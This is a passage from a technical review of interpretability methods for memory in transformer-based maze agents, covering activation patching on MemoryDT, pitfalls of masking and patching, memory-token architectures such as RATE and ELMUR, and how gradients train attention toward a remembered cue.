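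MemoryDT has three layers of eight heads each. Its 26-token context covers nine time steps, with three tokens per step except the last, which omits the action the network has to predict. The agent reaches the junction after four steps forward, so the instruction is still well inside the context. Bloom labels the first observation S5 and the one at the junction S9 because padding fills the earlier positions.

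MemoryDT walks to the end of the corridor, then turns towards the matching object if its return-to-go is 0.90 and the other way if it is 0. The turn is the only decision on this route that depends on the instruction. If the experimenter forces the opposite turn, the agent normally just walks forward from there.

In one first-layer head, with the return-to-go at 0.90, the observation and action tokens attended to S5, the only observation on the usual route that shows the instruction, but the return-to-go tokens did not. When Bloom changed the return-to-go to 0, the observation tokens still attended to S5, but the later action and return-to-go tokens now attended to the return-to-go token of step 7. Bloom did not explain this change. A single attention map describes only one setting of the inputs, even when the agent sees the same maze.

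For the patching experiment, Bloom used the arrangement with the key on the left and the ball on the right. When the instruction was a key, the left-right logit difference at the junction was −0.066, so the network had almost no preference. When the instruction was a ball, the difference was −8.275, a strong preference for turning right. Patching one location at a time showed that information about the instruction passed from S5 to S9, the token from which the network predicts the turn, without being relayed by the observation tokens in between. The network thus retrieved the information directly, although it had enough layers to use a longer route.

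Bloom gives the return-to-go in this experiment as 0, but the numbers fit 0.90 better. When the instruction is a ball, turning right leads to the matching object, so an agent aiming for a high return should turn right. Bloom also reports that with a key as the instruction and a return-to-go of 0, the network turned right 88% of the time. A rate that high requires a difference of −2 or lower, not −0.066. The write-up probably swaps the two settings, which would not affect the finding about where the information went.

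A more serious weakness is that the clean run had almost no preference. If a patch simply destroyed the network's ability to choose, the left-right difference would be about 0, and the restored difference would be

(0 + 8.275) ÷ (−0.066 + 8.275) = 1.01

A damaging patch would therefore look like a perfect repair. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of such false positives. Damage is not the most likely explanation here, because Bloom inserted activations from a real episode and the effect appeared in specific places. But the arrangement with the ball on the left would make a better test. The network has a strong preference there with either instruction, so a patch that erased that preference would score about 0.5 instead of 1.

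### What remained unexplained in MemoryDT

Bloom also patched activations between runs that differed in the return-to-go. The corrupted run's value differed from the clean run's at every step, because MemoryDT had not been trained on episodes in which the return-to-go varied. This moved the left-right difference from −0.066 to −5.096. Patching the output of the middle layer's feedforward network restored 0.87 of the difference, but patching the output of the last layer's feedforward network restored nothing. Bloom found this strange and suspected either a mistake or an effect of unfamiliar activations.

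Both results can be correct, however, because the middle layer's output stays in the residual stream and can affect the action scores without passing through the last feedforward network. Path patching could test this explanation because it lets a patched activation affect only one chosen later component. Bloom planned to use it but had not yet done so.

The network also behaved oddly in the key-left arrangement. With a key as the instruction and a return-to-go of about 0.90, it did not settle on a turn at the junction. If it always took its highest-scoring action, it turned right twice, saw the instruction again, turned right once more and collected the reward. This "look back" happened in only one of the four versions of the maze. Bloom argues that the network had the information it needed, since with a return-to-go of 0 it usually turned towards the wrong object. It is unclear why it did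 not use that information to turn towards the correct object at once. A success rate would not have revealed the problem, because the agent still reached the correct object.

Bloom writes that the analysis had produced "No well understood circuits (yet)". A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. The patching results show where the network carries the instruction on its way to the junction token, but not how it then combines the instruction with the arrangement of the far objects to compute the exclusive-or. In later work, Bloom and Bailey changed the network's behaviour by editing an "instruction feature" in its observation tokens.

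### Inputs the network has never seen

An intervention can put a network into a state that never occurred in training, and the agent may then fail because the state is unfamiliar, even if it did not need the cue. Masking is prone to this problem. When the invented agent's junction token cannot attend to the cue, the weight on each remaining token rises from 0.002 to 0.25. In a trained network, the head could then write something into the junction token that later layers never received during training.

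Zhang and Nanda measured how much unfamiliar inputs affect patching results in language models. They corrupted important words either by adding large random noise to their vectors or by replacing them with similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On a test of factual recall, the peak effect of patching was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. On another task, noise made a helpful head look harmful, probably because it disrupted the head's normal behaviour. They recommend replacement, which is easy in a gridworld because changing a key into a ball produces another ordinary episode.

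Patching can produce an unnatural state even when both episodes are ordinary. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example in which a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the point (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But it may activate a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs, and that pathway may happen to produce the expected answer.

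To test this danger, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt tested. When Liu and Chen used training to search for the most effective direction to patch, the search tended to find the planted pathways. Three kinds of pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. For these, 81% to 100% of the search's successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" depended mainly on the planted pathways. In unmodified models, no successful patch that copied a whole activation relied heavily on neurons outside that range.

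They also propose checking the result by repeating the patched run while holding every later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then measuring how much of the preference survives. A maze experiment could take these ranges from ordinary episodes that end in the same turn. The check caught 80% to 94% of the false successes from pathways with abnormal neuron values, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed in its normal range and only the combination was unusual. Copying whole token vectors between ordinary episodes is therefore a safer starting point than searching for a direction that works.

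### Backup heads and repeated views of the cue

A negative result can be misleading too. In some language models, disabling one head changes the output of other heads, which replaces part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier measurement in which this compensation replaced about 70% of it. If the same happened in a maze agent, zeroing a head that normally adds 4 to the left-right difference would reduce that difference by only 1.2, and the agent would probably still turn correctly. To detect this, an experimenter should disable the heads that attend to the cue both one at a time and all together, and record whether the remaining heads change their output.

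The agent may also have seen the cue more than once. In a Gridverse room, a beacon can stay in view while the agent turns and walks past it, so masking one of those observations would leave the others available. Even when the cue appears only once, tokens from later steps may contain copies of it. Once the agent has begun to turn, its last action also reveals which way it chose. A mask that only stops the junction token from attending to the original observation blocks none of these other sources.

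One control is to stop every later token, in every layer, from attending to any observation that shows the cue. If the agent now fails but succeeded under the narrower mask, it had another source of the cue. The wider mask also makes the input stranger, so a mask over the same number of corridor observations is a useful comparison. Another control is to change the cue in the maze itself, in every frame where it appears, and then restore individual observations by patching. Every copy starts out showing the new cue, so the experimenter can find which restored observations are enough to bring back the old turn.

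### Averages that hide the junction

In most mazes, only one action depends on the cue. Suppose an episode has 50 actions, all correct, and a mask makes the agent guess at the junction. Its average accuracy over all actions falls from 100% to 99%, even though it now fails half of its episodes. Averaging the effect of a mask over every step could therefore make the cue seem unimportant. Experimenters should measure the effect at the junction and report the other steps separately. This would also show whether the mask interferes with walking down the corridor, which they could mistake for forgetting if they looked only at the overall success rate.

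The exclusive-or in MiniGrid-Memory can also make averages across episodes misleading. Replacing the key with a ball pushes a successful agent right in one arrangement and left in the other, so the average change in the left-right logit difference could be close to zero even if the replacement reversed the turn every time. Computing the restored logit difference for each pair of episodes before averaging avoids this, because the numerator and denominator change sign together.

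### Masking memories in language-model agents

In *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with much larger agents. These agents carry out tasks through text, such as finding and heating objects in a simulated house, and their prompt includes a record of a similar past task. On the household tasks, an agent based on Qwen-2.5-7B scored 45.5 with a fixed example and 70.9 with this record.

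For each language model, Hong and colleagues identified the heads that attend most to useful parts of the record. Masking ten of these heads in the Qwen agent removed much of the benefit of the memory, while masking ten random heads had only a minor effect. They then divided each record into segments and scored each segment by the attention it received from the best five heads. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the segments clearly hurt performance, but removing the lowest-scoring fifth hardly did.

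This is better evidence than an attention map alone, since the attention scores predicted which memories the agent could do without. But Hong and colleagues deleted the segments from the prompt, so the test does not show that the information reached the action through those particular heads. They also summed attention over the words they counted in each segment, which favours long segments. Removing the top fifth may therefore have deleted more text, and deleting equal amounts would be a fairer comparison.

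*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in agents that search for information. The most recent observation received about 10% of the attention, the one before it 1.7%, and each older one about 0.7%. Removing old observations was relatively safe. In a T-maze, however, the agent needs the cue even though it is an old observation, so age is a poor guide to which observations a maze agent can lose.

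Hong and colleagues also found agents that attended to the right memory but still acted wrongly. In one household task, the agent had to heat a mug. It attended to the memory segment that described heating, but opened the microwave instead. The segment contained misleading wording about opening the microwave. After the researchers' system corrected the wording, the agent attended to the same segment and heated the mug.

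## What is stored: the cue, a worked-out answer or the agent's own path

Masking and patching can show that an agent's turn depends on an earlier token, but not what information the agent gets from it. The token may contain the cue as the agent saw it, or an answer the network has already worked out. Some agents also have special memory tokens, which carry a summary of the past and do not belong to any time step. An agent can also keep the cue outside the network, for example by taking a different path after each cue.

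| What the agent uses | Where it is | Test and expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The cue as seen | The token for the cue's observation | Patch in a token with the same cue but a different correct turn: the turn stays the same |
| A worked-out answer | An earlier token that has taken in other information | The same patch: the turn changes |
| A summary | Memory tokens | Exchange the memory tokens of two episodes with different cues: the turn changes |
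| A trace in its behaviour | The time step, or the last few observations and actions | Lead the agent along the same path at the same pace after either cue: it guesses |

In a simple T-maze, no experiment on ordinary episodes can show whether the agent stores the cue or the answer, because "the sign pointed left" and "turn left" always occur together. MiniGrid-Memory can separate the two because the correct turn also depends on the positions of the two far objects. On the small map that Bloom and Bailey used, the agent sees all three objects at the first step. The network could therefore retrieve the first object and combine it with the arrangement at the junction, or it could work out the turn at the first step and retrieve that.

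Suppose the first object is a key and the far key is on the left, so the correct turn is left. An experimenter replaces the first observation's representation after the first layer with the corresponding one from another episode. The agent still sees the original arrangement when it reaches the junction.

| Episode that supplies the token | Turn if the token carries the object | Turn if the token carries the answer |
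|---|---|---|
| First object a key, far key on the right | Left | Right |
| First object a ball, far key on the left | Right | Right |
| First object a ball, far key on the right | Right | Left |

A patch that changes only the first object, as in the middle row, gives the same result either way. Bloom's experiment on MemoryDT used this kind of patch, so it showed where the information was but not which form it took.

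### The cue as a direction

Bloom and Bailey looked for the cue in MemoryDT's observation embeddings, the vectors that enter the network before any attention takes place. MemoryDT has a separate vector for each kind of object at each position in its view. The design does not link the vectors for "key at column 2, row 6" and "key at column 0, row 5", even though both can refer to the same key. The first object appears at column 2, row 6 when the agent stands at the start, at column 4, row 2 when it looks back from the end of the corridor, and at column 0, row 5 after an early turn.

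Bloom and Bailey compared the directions of all the key and ball vectors and found that the vectors for these positions formed a group. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Two directions accounted for 85% of the variance in the group. The first, which accounted for about 60%, separated keys from balls regardless of position. Bloom and Bailey call it the "instruction feature", after their name for the cue. The key and ball vectors for the same position tended to have components of similar size and opposite sign along this direction. The second direction had no clear meaning.

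If the network reads the cue from this direction, adding decoy objects should change the cue it reads. Suppose a key in the usual place adds 1 to the instruction feature and a ball at any of these positions subtracts 1. A key and two balls then give −1, the same as a single ball. Bloom and Bailey left the real object in the first observation and added two decoys of the other kind, at column 0, row 5 and column 4, row 2, a combination that never occurred in training. After four steps forward, they measured the restored logit difference at the junction, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually swapping the first object.

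The two decoys together mostly produced between 0.80 and 0.90 of the full effect, and at most 0.92. Bloom and Bailey found that the decoys changed the instruction feature less than a real swap did, which probably explains the shortfall. For example, if each decoy subtracts only 0.9, the total falls from 1 to −0.8 rather than to −1, and a network that responds in proportion would show (−0.8 − 1) ÷ (−1 − 1) = 0.9 of the effect.

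However, MemoryDT does not always respond in proportion. If it did, one decoy would have half the effect of a swap. This happened in roughly half of the cases, but in others the decoy had almost no effect. In one version of the maze, a single added key had an effect of 0.43 at one position and 0.03 at the other. Some of the curves relating the feature to the logit difference were nearly straight and others were S-shaped, which may mean that the network uses different mechanisms in different versions of the maze.

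An added object could also influence the network through some other part of its vector, so Bloom and Bailey tried changing only the amount of the instruction feature in the first observation. The logit differences followed very similar curves, so the decoys seem to work through this feature. The decoys also worked on a second network, which had a different kind of feedforward layer and was trained on the same recordings, and sometimes affected it more than a real swap did.

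Reversing the feature did not always reverse the turn. The network's preference did not switch sides when the far key was on the left and the return-to-go was 0.892, the highest a perfect agent could earn. This matches Bloom's earlier measurements in the same arrangement, where MemoryDT strongly preferred right after a ball but had almost no preference after a key. The network therefore computes the exclusive-or only imperfectly. The decoys' share of the effect does not measure this, since it can be close to 1 even when a real swap also fails to reverse the turn.

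These experiments give good evidence that the turn depends on a direction in the first observation's token. The agent's path cannot have carried the cue, because the agent took the same four steps to the junction in every run. But Bloom and Bailey edited the token before the first layer. If the feedforward network in that layer works out the turn from the first observation, their edit would change the stored answer as well as the stored object.

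Some of the processing may happen early. The vectors for the far objects as seen from the start also formed an organised group, with one direction for their arrangement, even though the agent sees the same objects again at the junction. This is only weak evidence, because the recordings include episodes in which the agent strayed from its usual route, and the network may have needed the early view to predict its actions in those episodes. A much better test would be to patch from an episode with both the other object and the other arrangement, as in the last row of the table above.

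### Answers worked out in advance

Fang and Rajan found stronger signs of stored answers. Their network, which chooses actions from a supplied record of exploration, has three layers with four heads each and no position vectors. In new 5 × 5 gridworlds, it came close to the best possible return once the record contained a single visit to the reward. When the record showed only a roundabout route to the reward, the network took the shortest route in over 60% of simulations, compared with 2% for random choices, and often passed through cells missing from the record.

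Two results suggest that the query token does not plan by searching the record for a chain of moves that leads to the reward. Such a search would require it to attend to places along the way. Fang and Rajan masked the query token's attention to every record token that involved a given place, one layer at a time, and measured how much worse the network predicted the best action. Masking places in the middle of the path made no difference in gridworlds or tree mazes. A separate measure of how much each record token influenced the choice was high near the agent and near the reward, but low in between.

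The network might also estimate how valuable each place is, as Q-learning does. Fang and Rajan tested this with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a fact from a network's internal vectors. If the probe also works in mazes it was not trained on, the vectors contain that fact in a form that is easy to read. In the gridworlds, a probe could read the value of the agent's place from the query token, but it did better when they defined value by straight-line distance to the reward instead of the number of moves, so it was probably reading the layout of the maze. In the tree mazes, the values it read were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward.

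The gridworld network seems to work out a direction instead. By the second layer, a probe could locate the agent to within about one cell and read the angle from there to the reward. Masking did harm only in this layer, and only when it hid tokens near the agent or the reward. Fang and Rajan therefore suggest that the second layer compares the two positions. For instance, if the reward is three cells to the right and two cells up, the angle is about 34° above the horizontal, and a step to the right is a good choice. This doesn't require a known path, which would explain the shortcuts.

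Probes could also decode a position and the direction of the reward from the record's tokens. The model works out these answers in advance for the places in the record, but not for the agent's own place, because the causal mask stops the record's tokens from attending to the query.

A probe can decode information that a network does not use, and the gridworld network probably does not depend on these stored directions. A token from before the explorer's first visit to the reward cannot contain the reward's direction, because it cannot attend to later tokens. Yet the network did equally well from places that appeared only in this early part of the record. Fang and Rajan take this as a sign that the network does not rely solely on tokens that the reward has altered.

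The tree mazes give better evidence that it does. Each test maze is a branching tree with seven levels and 127 places, and the reward is at the end of one branch. From most places the best move is back towards the root. The agent should go left or right only at the six places on the route from the root to the reward. Its choice of move therefore has to depend on whether it is on this route and, if so, which branch leads to the reward. When Fang and Rajan removed the rewards from the record, the agent moved towards the root by default.

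They then forced the query token in the last layer to attend only to record tokens that involved the agent's present place. The network's choice did not change. In their original form, these tokens describe moves to and from neighbouring places and usually say nothing about where the reward is. A probe found two further facts in them by the time they reached the last layer:

- whether the move lies on the route to the reward, in either direction
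- which action would undo the move

An agent can choose a branch if a token holds both the action that undoes an earlier move and a mark that places the token on the route to the reward. Suppose the explorer once moved from a left branch back to the fork below it. The action that undoes this move is "left", so if the token also has the mark, an agent at the fork can read from this one token that it should go left.

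Further tests with forced attention fit this account. The network still chose correctly when the query token could attend only to moves on the route, whether they went towards the reward or away from it. It did worse when the token could attend only to moves that involved the same place but lay off the route.

Fang and Rajan also traced how the marks appear across the layers. The probe became accurate first for moves close to the reward and moves far from it, and later for those in between, where the network has to combine more moves to determine whether one belongs to the route. They suggest that the mark spreads through the record's tokens from the reward towards the root. The network may do something like planning after all, but among the record's tokens, before the query arrives. This is compatible with the masking results, which concern only what the query token reads.

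The evidence for the marks is incomplete. The query token gathers information in two layers before the last one, and forcing its attention does not remove that information. Moves off the route also differ from moves on it in more than the mark, since they lead to the wrong branch. A more direct test would replace the token for one move with the token for the same move in a copy of the maze where the reward is elsewhere, so that only what the network has added to the move would change.

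The findings show that a transformer can store intermediate results in its context. But the network learned by supervision, from the records of an explorer that walked mostly at random, so they do not show that an agent learning from its own rewards would discover this method. A T-maze with one sign also gives such an agent little to work out in advance.

### Memory tokens

When the cue is older than the context, the junction token cannot attend to it, and the network needs another way to carry it forward. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* describes an agent, RATE for short, that divides each episode into segments and processes them one after another. Like a Decision Transformer, it learns from recorded episodes and uses three tokens per step. It adds a small number of memory tokens, ten in the T-maze, and places a copy of them on both sides of every segment:

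memory, steps of the segment, memory

The causal mask makes both copies of the memory necessary. Tokens in the segment can attend only backwards, so they read from the copy in front. Only the copy at the end can attend to the whole segment and store what happened in it. The network then passes this updated memory to the next segment.

In a long corridor, this can gradually erase the cue. The cue enters the memory in the first segment, but the network rewrites the memory after every later segment, even though nothing new has happened. RATE therefore adds an attention step between segments, called the "memory retention valve". The old memory tokens supply the queries and the new ones supply the keys and values, so the old memory determines what to take from the new.

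The researchers trained versions of the agent on corridors of up to 150 steps, in five segments of 30, and tested them on longer ones. The table shows each version's success rates.

| Version | 150 steps | 360 steps | 600 steps | 900 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the valve | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without the valve | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Valve with old and new memory exchanged | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

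The paper also offers a theorem about the valve. Under certain assumptions, the size of the memory after an update is at least

1 − √(2(1 − α/m))

times its previous size, where m is the number of memory tokens and α, at most 1, measures how well the new memory lines up with the old. With ten tokens and α = 1, this comes to 1 − √1.8, or about −0.34. A negative lower limit guarantees nothing, and the formula gives a positive one only when there is a single memory token. The case for the valve therefore rests on the experiments.

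RATE, trained on corridors of up to 900 steps, succeeded every time at all tested lengths within that range and still did well at 9,600 steps (28,800 tokens). A plain Decision Transformer's success rate dropped to about 50% once the corridor was longer than its context.

To find out what the memory tokens contain, the researchers replaced them with random noise in a trained agent that processed the T-maze in three segments of 30 steps. The agent still walked to the junction, but its success rate fell to 50%. Noise can disrupt a network in many ways, but the agent could still find its way down the corridor, so the memory tokens evidently carried the cue and weren't needed for walking. Swapping the memory tokens between episodes with different cues would be a better test, because the agent should then reliably turn the wrong way instead of guessing.

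Another comparison gave a Decision Transformer the correct direction in an extra token at both ends of its context, to simulate perfect memory. This model succeeded every time, even at 900 steps, where RATE succeeded in 90% of episodes. Corridor length was evidently not an obstacle in itself, so RATE's remaining failures probably come from losing the cue.

RATE's last segment no longer contains the cue's observation, so an attention map of that segment cannot show attention to it. The published maps show attention to the memory tokens instead. Like the Decision Transformer's bright column at the cue, these maps indicate where the information may come from, but only the noise test shows that the agent depends on it.

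Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2026), in *ELMUR*, give every layer its own memory slots. Tokens read from the slots by attention, and after each segment the network updates the slot that has gone longest without a change. Once all the slots are full, the update blends the old content with the new:

new slot = λ × new content + (1 − λ) × old content

This agent solved every T-maze it was tested on, with corridors of up to a million steps, although its context held only ten. The blending rule alone cannot explain this, because with two slots per layer and λ = 0.05, a slot's old content would lose half its weight after about 14 updates, or some 270 steps. However, the network computes the new content partly from the old, so it must have copied the cue into the new content at each update. By the end of a million-step corridor, the cue has been recopied many thousands of times.

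Cherepanov and colleagues also used probes to test whether the slots store colour, in a task where a robot arm sees a coloured cube and later has to pick the cube of that colour out of three. Before the first update, the probes were right about a third of the time, as expected by chance. Five steps into the episode, when the cube was gone, a probe on the first layer's slots was always right, and probes on the first three layers were almost always right when the robot had to choose. The probes and attention maps show only that the slots contain the colour and that the network attends to them, though Cherepanov and colleagues call these results strong causal evidence that the agent uses its memory. They also left out failed episodes, which might have shown whether the agent fails because it has lost the colour or despite still having it.

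### A cue kept in the agent's behaviour

An agent's actions affect what it sees later, so it can use them to record information for itself. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* reports an example in MiniGrid-Memory. It compares agents that could retrieve old observations from a separate store with a plain Transformer-XL agent that could not. The agents trained first on a small map with a context of 64 tokens, then on the 17 × 17 map with a context of five. The plain agent should have lost the cue on its way to the junction. It learned more slowly than the agents with a store but still solved the task, with an average return of 0.95.

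Videos of these episodes show that, with a context of five tokens, the agent waited for a number of steps that depended on which object it had seen. Its input includes a vector that encodes the current time step, so it could use its arrival time at the junction to decide which way to turn, without remembering the object. For example, an agent could arrive at step 40 after seeing a key and at step 50 after seeing a ball.

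The researchers also trained agents without any position vectors and with a context of three tokens. These agents could not tell which time step they were at, but they took a path that depended on the cue. After seeing one object, the agent turned to the right and back every two steps as it moved. The last few observations showed whether it had been turning, and so which object it had seen. They also led it to keep turning, which added new evidence of the object before the old evidence dropped out of the context. Copying the last answer in the card task Repeat First works in much the same way.

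Neither habit reduces the reward much in this task. With 1,445 steps allowed on this map, ten wasted steps lower the reward for success by about 0.006, while guessing at the junction fails in half of the episodes. The agent can also learn the scheme gradually. Any accidental difference between its walks after seeing a key and after seeing a ball gives the network information it can use at the junction, and training can then strengthen that difference.

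Looking for attention to the cue will not reveal this kind of memory, because the cue's observation is outside the context by the time the agent reaches the junction. An agent that relies on the time step may not need to attend to any earlier token, since the query token already contains the information. An agent that relies on its path attends to recent observations of ordinary corridor. Someone who looked only at either agent's attention maps might conclude that it had forgotten the cue or that the task did not require memory.

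Masking and patching can be misleading for the same reason. If an experimenter replays a recorded episode and hides every observation of the cue, the timing and path of the original walk remain, so the agent may still turn correctly. Changing the key to a ball in the recording might also have no effect, because the agent would still be following the path it takes after seeing a key. A probe would find the cue in the query token at the junction, but that would not show that the network had carried it there.

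The same problem can arise in an agent with a long context, which may both attend to the cue and behave differently because of it. If the experimenter masks the cue's observation, the agent could use its own path as a substitute, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that attending to the cue served no purpose.

A simple first check, which does not require access to the network, is to collect many episodes and try to predict the cue from the agent's arrival time and last few actions. If the predictions are no better than chance, the agent's behaviour probably does not carry the cue. If they are accurate, the experimenter can take control of the agent after it has seen the cue, move it to the junction along the same path at the same pace in every episode, and then let it choose. An agent that relied on its behaviour should now do no better than chance. A stronger test is to show the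 agent a ball and then move it along the path it normally takes after seeing a key. If it turns as if it had seen a key, its path affects the choice more than the observation does.

*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* presents videos but no experiment of this kind. The evidence for the trick is still fairly strong, because the agents move in visibly different ways depending on the cue and their contexts are so short. But some of the information may have been carried another way, because the layers of a Transformer-XL can together reach further back than any single layer's context.

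The result complicates the usual test for long-term memory, in which the experimenter makes the context shorter than the distance between the cue and the junction. An agent that passes may have a memory inside the network, or it may have found a way to do without one. Which conclusion is justified depends largely on the maze's design. Ni and colleagues' Passive T-Maze leaves no time to wait or wander. RATE's version allows only two steps more than the length of the corridor, and its recordings came from a program that already had the correct route. MiniGrid-Memory leaves plenty of spare time. RATE also did well there, on maps of up to 501 × 501 cells after training only on 41 × 41, but the noise test that linked its success to the memory tokens used the T-maze.

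## Learning which observation to remember

Observation credit means learning which past observation matters for a present decision. Before training, nothing in the network marks the cue as more important than the corridor cells that follow it. A transformer whose context covers the whole episode may therefore have the cue available and still guess at the junction. Action credit instead means learning which past action led to a later reward. In the Passive T-Maze, the reward comes right after the turn, so the agent can easily learn that the turn led to it. It is harder to learn that the correct turn depended on a cue seen many steps earlier.

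GTrXL seems to have failed in the Endless T-Maze because it didn't learn which observation to credit for the reward, since the cue was well within the agent's memory and the reward came immediately after the turn.

### The signal from the junction

Training computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect the loss, a measure of the network's error. The gradient travels backwards along the connections that carried information forwards. Attention connects the junction token directly to the cue token, so within a layer the gradient reaches the cue in one step, whether the corridor has five cells or 1,500.

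Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the gradient of the loss L for the score sᵢⱼ that token i gives to token j before the softmax:

∂L/∂sᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ (bᵢⱼ − b̄ᵢ), where bᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ is the value vector of token j, and uᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output. The product bᵢⱼ is negative if more attention to token j would reduce the loss, and b̄ᵢ is the attention-weighted average of these products. Training moves each score against its gradient, so it raises the scores of tokens that would help more than average. The gradient for the value vector is the sum of wᵢⱼuᵢ over all tokens i that attend to token j. Both formulas contain the attention weight, so both gradients are small while that weight is near zero.

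Suppose the invented agent from the five-cell corridor has just begun training. All its attention scores are 0, so every token gets the same weight. The cue's value is 0.1 after a left sign and −0.1 after a right sign, and every other token's value is 0. To keep the arithmetic short, the agent chooses only between left and right. The action score for left is 4 times the head's output, and the action score for right is −4 times the output.

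After a left sign, the head's output is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which makes the probability of a left turn 0.54. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and its gradient for the head's output is −8 × (1 − 0.54) = −3.68. For the cue, b is −3.68 × 0.1 = −0.368. It is 0 for the other four tokens, so the average is −0.074. The gradient on the cue's score is therefore

0.2 × (−0.368 + 0.074) = −0.059

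and a training step raises that score. The table repeats the calculation for longer corridors.

| Tokens in the context | Weight on the cue | Gradient on the cue's score | Gradient on the cue's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.059 | −0.74 |
| 50 | 0.02 | −0.0078 | −0.079 |
| 1,500 | 0.00067 | −0.00027 | −0.0027 |
| 1,500 | 0.5 | −0.080 | −1.6 |

In the last row, the corridor is as long as in the row above, but the head already puts half of its attention on the cue, so the signal is stronger than in the five-cell corridor. Distance matters only because a longer corridor adds tokens that share the initial attention.

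The example also depends on the cue's value already weakly encoding the direction. When the cue points right, both the value and the gradient at the head's output change sign, so their product stays negative and the cue's score rises again. If the value were 0.1 for both directions, left and right episodes would push the score in opposite directions and their effects would almost cancel. The head therefore has to start copying the direction before it can learn to attend to the cue.

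According to *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025), the score gradient has the same form as a policy-gradient update in which the tokens are actions, each with its own reward. This comparison helps explain the slow start, because a token with almost no weight is like an action that a policy rarely tries.

### A plateau followed by a jump

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies this slow start in a task where the correct output depends on one of T tokens. In a simplified attention layer, the loss hardly changes for a long time and then falls sharply. The weights that process the relevant token's content improve first, while attention is still almost uniform. As they improve, the learning signal for attending to that token gets stronger. The added attention then helps those weights learn faster, so learning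 speeds up.

In this model, the plateau's length grows roughly in proportion to T√d, where d is the number of dimensions in each token. Zucchet and colleagues measured growth of about T^0.8 in a standard two-layer transformer. At that rate, going from 50 to 1,500 tokens would make the plateau about 15 times as long. Plain gradient descent was much slower than Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

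Repeating the important token within a sequence shortened the plateau. The measured rule predicts that the plateau with four copies is about a third as long as with one. A maze that keeps the cue in view for several steps may therefore be easier to learn than one that shows it once, even if the agent has to remember the same information in both.

These experiments supplied the correct output for every sequence. An agent trained with rewards learns only how well the turn it chose worked, so its learning signal at the junction is noisier. During the plateau, it may also settle into always turning the same way.

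### Recurrent networks and cached states

In an LSTM, the error signal at the junction must pass back through every step of the corridor. Along the direct path through a memory cell, each step multiplies the gradient by the forget gate, a number between 0 and 1. With a gate of 0.99, only about 0.0000003 of the gradient remains after 1,499 steps. With a gate of 0.999, about 0.22 remains, far more than the weight of 0.00067 that uniform attention gives the cue. An LSTM can have the stronger learning signal, but only if its gates stay almost fully open throughout the corridor and the cue entered the cell in the first place.

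Kerg, Kanuparthi and colleagues (2020), in *Untangling tradeoffs between recurrence and self-attention in neural networks*, prove a related result for recurrent networks with added attention. With uniform attention, the gradient to a past state shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/T, while in a plain recurrent network it usually shrinks exponentially. They note that attention typically starts uniform, so this case describes early training fairly well.

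In Transformer-XL and GTrXL, the gradient stops at the cached vectors. As Li, Huang and Duan (2026) point out in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, the key and value matrices still learn from the cached positions, so a head can learn to find a cached cue and copy its direction.

However, if the encoder gives left and right signs almost the same vector, an error at the junction cannot train it to make those vectors more different. The error also cannot train the network to relay the cue through a corridor token in an earlier segment. *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022) lets gradients flow between segments through a few memory tokens, so an error in a late segment can change what the network learns to write into those tokens in earlier segments.

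### Telling the agent where to look

AttentionTuner, introduced by Yue, Liu and Stone (2024) in *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations*, avoids the weak signal by telling the network which past step to attend to. It learns from recorded expert episodes, which include the correct action at every step, and from pairs (p, q). Each pair means that the agent should recall the observation from step p when it acts at step q. A program generated these pairs in the main experiments, though a person could also supply them.

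The pairs form a matrix E, with a 1 for each pair and a 0 everywhere else. An additional loss compares this matrix with the attention weights of one head in the first of the network's four layers:

memory loss = −(1/n²) Σ [Eᵢⱼ ln wᵢⱼ + (1 − Eᵢⱼ) ln(1 − wᵢⱼ)]

where n is the length of the episode. Yue and colleagues multiply this by 10 and add it to the ordinary loss for predicting the expert's actions.

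The logarithm makes the method suitable for an untrained head. Before scaling, the term −ln w puts a gradient of −(1 − w) on the cue's score, which is close to −1 when w is near zero. This gradient has the same sign whether the cue is left or right and does not depend on the value vector, so the head can learn to attend to the cue before it has learned what to copy from it. However, dividing by n² weakens the term in long episodes.

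Yue and colleagues tested the method on six grid tasks and compared it with the same transformer trained without the memory loss. The table gives the average success rates in percent.

| Task | What the agent has to recall | Without the memory loss | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar Mayhem | Ten movement commands, in order | 20.8 | 99.8 |
| Mystery Path | Safe cells on an invisible path | 97.3 | 98.7 |
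| Searing Spotlights | Its starting position and all its moves, to work out where it is in the dark | 62.2 | 64.2 |
| Hallway | An object in the first room, to find the hallway with a matching one | 53.2 | 99.9 |
| Ordering | The order in which 18 coloured objects appeared | 59.4 | 99.9 |
| Counting | Whether an object has appeared an odd or even number of times | 6.0 | 6.5 |

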